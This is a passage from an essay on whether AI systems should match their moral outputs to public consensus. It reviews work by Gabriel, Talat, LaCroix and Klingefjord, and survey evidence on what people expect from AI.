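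In Qiu and colleagues' model, by contrast, an AI that gives more weight to what people tell it makes lock-in more likely, because it counts its own influence as new evidence. To avoid this, the AI would have to give less weight to the opinions it had influenced while learning quickly from the rest, so a developer would need to know which opinions the AI had influenced.

The remaining option is to weaken the pull. Halving $\alpha$ in the worked example reduces the lag from 0.3 to 0.2. A chatbot could set out several reasonable views instead of recommending one, or a writing assistant could avoid completing sentences about contested issues. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the share of AI agents low where a group wants to shape its own norms, and disclosing which participants are AI. Their participants were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written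 it, although the reverse was true of the six people in the group with 18 agents. Glickman and Sharot found that disclosure can also increase an AI's influence, as their program influenced people more when they knew it was an AI than when they were told its answers came from another person.

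## Should AI outputs follow consensus at all?

Suppose a developer could measure a society's consensus accurately, keep an AI system up to date with it and stop the system from influencing the opinions it follows. The developer would still need a reason to make the system's outputs match that consensus. The strongest argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People disagree about morality, and evidence and reasoning won't end the disagreement.
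2. No developer has the authority to settle moral disagreements for everyone else.
3. A widely shared judgement is a fair basis for systems that affect everyone.
4. Therefore, the outputs of such systems should follow widely shared judgements, and change when those judgements change.

Much of the reasoning for following consensus comes from Rawls, and Gabriel (2020) applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason alone. Building the theory into AI would therefore impose the developer's values on people who reject them, which could lead to domination if the technology is powerful.

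### Are the premises true?

Some survey evidence suggests that many moral disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans on their moral views. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most people who didn't think it immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% of respondents thought they were unlikely to change their mind on a moral belief in the next ten years. They may be wrong, since many older Americans changed their minds about interracial marriage.

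Disagreement also limits the argument, because the more people disagree, the fewer widely shared judgements there are to follow. The argument therefore covers only questions on which people agree, or principles general enough for people with opposing views to accept.

Developers lack the authority to settle moral questions for everyone, but they can't avoid making moral choices. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that no technology used on a large scale is neutral, because it makes some outcomes more likely and others less. They cite Robert Moses's low bridges in New York, which limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. A developer who follows consensus still chooses which population to consult, how to word the questions and how much agreement to require. These choices are less intrusive than choosing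 the answer directly, but they can still determine it, as the dispute over forced choices in the Moral Machine showed.

Authority also matters more for some systems than for others. Gabriel thinks that less powerful AI may not need public endorsement, while systems that make national or international decisions may need it. A small company that sells a chatbot based on Catholic teaching to people who want one does not impose that teaching on anyone.

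The premise about fairness is the most doubtful. Even if developers lack authority, a majority may lack it too. Someone who tells a pollster that assisted dying is wrong hasn't voted on what a chatbot should tell a stranger with a terminal illness. The argument also requires consensus to be fairer than alternatives such as a list of basic rights, and most objections to consensus-matching are reasons to doubt that.

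### Majorities have been wrong

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of a situation and outputs a moral verdict. They trained it on a large collection of people's judgements, drawing heavily on Reddit posts and paid online workers. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues object that this approach treats the average view as correct.

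Talat and colleagues contrast moral questions with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Anybody could check the ox's weight, whereas an average of moral judgements often just reflects what the majority already thinks. In some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold anti-Roma views. They also point to slavery and homophobia, which Americans once widely accepted.

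Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of the moral views people hold, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues replied that any system that outputs moral verdicts tells people what they ought to do. The same objection would apply to a consensus-matching chatbot if it told users that something was wrong, but not if it told them that most people in their country thought so.

Defenders of consensus can answer that everyone else is fallible too, which is a good reply to anyone who wants developers to rely on their own judgement. In 1958, when few Americans approved of interracial marriage, a developer with typical views would have made the same mistake as the public. A system updated to match consensus would at least have improved as opinion did.

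It is a weaker reply to the Roma example, because that kind of error is predictable. The majority is judging a group it dislikes, and it isn't harmed if it is wrong. A developer doesn't need a complete moral theory to see the danger in letting such opinions decide who gets a flat.

Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the harder case of a whole society that is wrong without knowing it. They cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that some institutions and social practices make systematic moral error less likely. If open criticism is one of those practices, it matters whether an AI system gives only the prevailing view or also the case against it.

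### What people believe and what is right

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using the Moral Machine website as a benchmark for scoring AI systems. If the website's visitors preferred to save more lives, a system that does the same gets a higher score, and researchers may conclude that it is more ethical. But the score only measures how close the system is to the visitors' average opinion. LaCroix writes that it is a fallacy to suppose AI systems ought to reason in a certain way because most people do.

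He also thinks researchers misunderstand what moral dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in an article about abortion, to work out why harming someone can seem permissible in one case but not in another. Philosophers vary the details of such cases until people's intuitions change, and then look for an explanation. The cases are hard by design, so they can't serve as a test with correct answers.

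Someone who denies that moral facts exist could reply that opinion is all there is to measure. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but says researchers usually present their scores as measuring ethics, not acceptability. He thinks this is especially risky now that companies do most AI research, since customers are likely to trust a product more if it has a reputation for being ethical.

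The numbered argument doesn't commit this fallacy. Its premise about fairness is already a moral claim, and its conclusion is about what a system should output, not which moral judgements are true. LaCroix's objection therefore rules out calling an output correct because it matches consensus, but doesn't rule out matching consensus for the sake of fairness.

Gabriel also separates what people believe from what is morally true, and writes that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people could be mistaken. He gives another reason to follow shared beliefs, which holds whether or not moral facts exist. Shared values help communities cooperate and keep their relationships stable, so it may be prudent for AI systems to respect them.

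### Silencing minorities

A consensus-matching system can give a minority less influence than its size justifies, as the mathematics of averaging showed. Talat and colleagues add that dissenters lose the chance to argue. They think a society forms its ethical views through debate, so people need a right to contest moral judgements. They call a system like Delphi "populism without democracy" because it appeals to a majority but gives nobody a way to take part or reply.

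It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for the verdicts. The workers who supplied the judgements don't control how the system combines them, and a company can present the result as public opinion. Talat and colleagues note that EU data protection law lets people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights, but doubt that users of a system like Delphi would have much opportunity to do so.

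Requiring agreement across groups would deal with part of this objection. A judgement in favour of discriminating against Roma would fail if the developer counted Roma as a group and surveyed enough of them. A chatbot can also report that a minority disagrees and why. But neither measure lets people contest a decision that has already gone against them. If a landlord used a program to rank housing applicants, somebody would still need the power to hear complaints and change the result.

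### Which society counts?

A company may offer the same chatbot in a hundred countries. The obvious solution is to follow each country's own consensus, and Gabriel finds this appealing up to a point. He gives three reasons why it isn't enough:

- Some societies widely support practices that are oppressive, and controlling a territory doesn't entitle anyone to decide how AI is used there.
- Societies with decent but different moral views still come into conflict, and AI systems that follow each society's view could repeat those conflicts.
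- Advanced AI may be hard to divide by country. Governments have shaped the internet locally, but its basic design is still shared.

The last reason has weakened since 2020. Naming a country in the prompt brings a language model's answers much closer to that country's surveyed values, so developers can adapt a chatbot to a country to some extent. The other two reasons still apply. Adaptation also doesn't help when a system affects people in several countries at once, as when a multinational company uses one program to screen job applicants.

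The alternative is a consensus that spans societies. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which people endorse for different reasons. Some believe that life is sacred, others see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and scholars have found justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But agreement is widest on rights that forbid harm, which give an AI system little guidance on what else it should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

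Codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel describes a review of 84 codes by Jobin and colleagues, who found that the codes converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed about what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. This agreement is much weaker than a global consensus, and it reflects the views of the organisations that write codes more than those of the people who live with AI.

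### Reformers start as a minority

Talat and colleagues use the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of LGBTQ people to show that moral change depends on people who reject the prevailing view. A system that gave everyone the majority's answer would disadvantage them, and if it also influenced its users, it could contribute to value lock-in.

A defender of following consensus could reply that reform movements aren't always right. For an AI system to be ahead of public opinion, someone has to choose which minority it should follow, and developers lack the authority to make that choice. The system could instead explain reformers' arguments to anyone who asks, without adopting them. Reformers would then be roughly where they are now, with a minority view that others can hear. This wouldn't help in a case such as lending, where the system has to act on one view or another.

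*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) makes a related objection. People's values improve as they meet new situations and notice things they had overlooked. Averaging people's values or choosing the most popular ones discards what those who have learned the most could teach the others. The objection also applies to Polis, which looks for values that diverse groups share.

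#### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues propose asking people which values are wiser, instead of which they hold. Their method has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a specific request, such as a parent's question about disobedient children. It asks what the participant would pay attention to in responding, and turns the answers into a short description called a values card.
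2. Participants see pairs of cards and judge whether one is wiser than the other for that request. A wiser value is one that makes the other unnecessary, because it captures what mattered about it or balances it with other concerns.
3. The judgements form a network, the moral graph, in which links run from each value to the ones people consider wiser. The values that come out on top for a request would guide the model's replies.

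A trial of this method with 500 Americans used three deliberately divisive requests, including a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% considered the final graph fair, even if the group hadn't voted their own value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts.

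The trial shows that people will sometimes recognise another person's value as better than their own, which an average can't capture. But participants judged the process and the graph rather than a chatbot's replies, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. Their method also still relies on participants agreeing about which changes in values are improvements, and a prejudice that most of them share could influence those judgements too.

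### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel's defence is that AI alignment doesn't need to find the true moral theory. It needs principles that people widely consider fair, although they go on disagreeing about morality. Moral error is then less damaging to the proposal, because nobody has claimed that the principles are true. He considers three ways of finding them:

- **Overlapping consensus.** Developers look for principles that already have one, as human rights may.
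- **A veil of ignorance.** In this thought experiment of Rawls's, people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.
- **Democratic decision.** People discuss and vote on the principles. Voting can give the result legitimacy, because people have actively endorsed it.

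Gabriel's defence supports a weaker conclusion than the numbered argument's. Matching consensus on particular questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, is different from finding agreed principles for how an AI system should respond when people disagree about abortion. The veil of ignorance doesn't use people's actual opinions. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since we may be making errors as serious as those of the past.

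The defence therefore works best when the consensus is about how AI should behave, as in the public constitution that Huang and colleagues collected. Such agreement is easier to find, but it can be vague. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the same consultation produced statements saying, for example, that the AI should be fun, which could mean almost anything.

#### Limits set by rights

Rights can protect people from a hostile consensus by excluding certain outputs no matter how many people support them. A developer would first remove the outputs that violate a right, then use consensus to choose among the rest. Gabriel describes a similar structure in Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm others.

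Somebody has to decide which rights count. Letting the developer decide brings back the problem of authority, while letting the public decide would allow a majority to remove protections it finds inconvenient. The best answer may be to use international human rights as limits. They have support across many societies and have lasted for decades, so a broad, long-standing consensus would restrict a local and recent one. Gabriel notes, however, that human rights mainly govern how states treat people. Developers would have to work out what these rights require of a chatbot or a lending program.

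#### Consensus after deliberation

Another defence is to follow what people think after they have discussed a question, not their immediate survey answers. This deals with some ill-informed and careless answers, and it gives dissenters a chance to persuade the rest, which Talat and colleagues want. Gabriel also suggests using debate to compare proposals when voting rules produce paradoxes.

Deliberation can make a group's views less representative of the public's. Suppose 200 people chosen at random spend a weekend discussing assisted dying, and support among them rises from 55% to 75%. The new figure may be better informed, but the rest of the country hasn't heard the discussion and is still at 55%. A system that followed the 200 would be applying a judgement that the public might come to share but doesn't share now. A single weekend of discussion also can't replace a continuing right to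 object.

### When the question is about facts

The case for following consensus is weakest on factual questions. Researchers can test a medicine's effects, so disagreement about them doesn't have to be permanent, and telling people the result isn't unfair to them. An AI system should follow the evidence on such questions, even if most people believe something else.

Many questions combine facts and values, and Delphi's verdicts often failed to separate them. One output was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant, which three of its creators rated as approximately correct. Talat and colleagues note that medical researchers disagree about whether moderate amounts carry a risk, and that the main American body of obstetricians recommended moderate consumption. "You shouldn't" is also a moral judgement about how much risk a pregnant woman may take. An assistant that separated the two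 would give her the evidence, including the experts' disagreement, and leave the decision to her. Another output, that it's bad to drink soy milk if you're allergic to soy, is hardly a moral judgement.

Facts and values are harder to separate when a moral consensus rests on a factual mistake, such as support for a punishment that people wrongly believe deters crime. A developer could test this by giving a sample of the public the correct information and asking them again. The abortion answers suggest that many people would keep their moral views, but the test would show which views depend on the mistake.

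### When there is no agreement

If the public is divided, the developer has no consensus to follow but still has to decide what the system does. A chatbot could withhold a verdict, present the range of views or leave the choice to the user. The table applies these options to the girl who asks whether to have an abortion.

| Option | What she receives | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a verdict | Medical and legal information, with no moral content | The chatbot doesn't take sides | She asked a moral question and gets no help with it |
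| Present the range of views | The main positions, including those within her own faith, and the reasons for them | She may find an argument she hadn't considered | Somebody has to decide which positions to include, and she may want support more than a survey of opinion |
| Leave the choice to her | Questions about what matters to her, and help in acting on her answers | The decision reflects her own values | The chatbot may simply reinforce her first thoughts, or those of whoever is putting pressure on her |

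None of these options is entirely neutral. If a chatbot withholds its verdict on abortion but readily condemns theft, its developer has decided which questions are open. The options can be combined, though, and some values in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial suggest how. People who disagree about abortion could accept two of these values, encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda and helping her find people with more life experience.

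Leaving the choice to the user is reasonable when the user bears most of the consequences, but not when the decision binds other people. If the owner of a driverless car chose a setting that always protects passengers, for example, pedestrians would bear the risk. Driverless cars and lending programs also can't avoid making a decision, because doing nothing is a decision too. They need a rule even when the public is divided, and the best a developer can offer is a fair procedure for choosing one and a way to challenge it later.

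### What people say they want

Surveys of what people want can show whether the people affected would accept AI that follows public opinion, which matters to anyone who defends that approach as fair. Using these surveys to prove that AI should follow public opinion would be circular, because it assumes that public opinion should decide the question.

Hobbhahn and colleagues asked Americans about seven ways of settling social policy, including democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts and choosing what most people consent to. People who disagreed about abortion mostly approved of the same procedures. When asked to imagine a future society of educated, well-meaning people in which a procedure had produced the opposite of their own view on abortion, respondents still approved, on average, of every procedure except following friends and family. But most respondents expected the procedures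 to produce results closer to their own views, which may explain some of the approval, and the sample wasn't nationally representative.

A follow-up survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe gave similar results when they changed only the wording. Approval fell when they described the decision-makers as having different moral or political views from the respondent, and it fell much further when they replaced the wise, well-meaning humans with equally wise and well-meaning AIs.

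Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target: Attitudes on "near-term" AI*, then asked 1,000 Americans what instructions a powerful AI should follow as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot worker. The options were:

- whatever the company that built it wants
- what a wide range of people say they prefer
- the values of the people using it
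- what its users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever the AI believes will have the best outcome for society

The instruction to follow the company did worst, which fits the premise that developers lack authority. Following the user did well except in the case of the government adviser, so respondents seem to accept user choice more in private matters than in public ones. The instruction to find the best outcome for society did best overall, ahead of asking a wide range of people, which was the option closest to matching consensus. But "the best outcome for society" is hard to object to, and respondents could interpret it according to their own idea of a good society.

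The forum post *Aligned with who?* notes that this is hard to reconcile with the follow-up survey, because the most popular instruction leaves the most to the AI's judgement. It suggests that the difference may be due to chance or to the follow-up's setting, an imagined society in which AIs made all the decisions.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

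| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in both countries rated the aspirational feature lowest, though still slightly above the midpoint of 4, so a developer who wanted AI to lead moral reform could claim only lukewarm public support. They also rated accuracy highly, which suggests they wouldn't want an assistant to repeat a popular but false belief.

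Supporters of free speech rated accuracy, safety and bias reduction as more important than other people did, although earlier research had often found them more opposed to moderating online content. The paper suggests that people may not see AI output as equivalent to human speech. If so, the public may accept limits on a chatbot that it would reject for a person. The survey didn't ask whether an AI system's moral judgements should follow the majority's, and its respondents answered as customers choosing a service, not as citizens deciding what AI may do to others.
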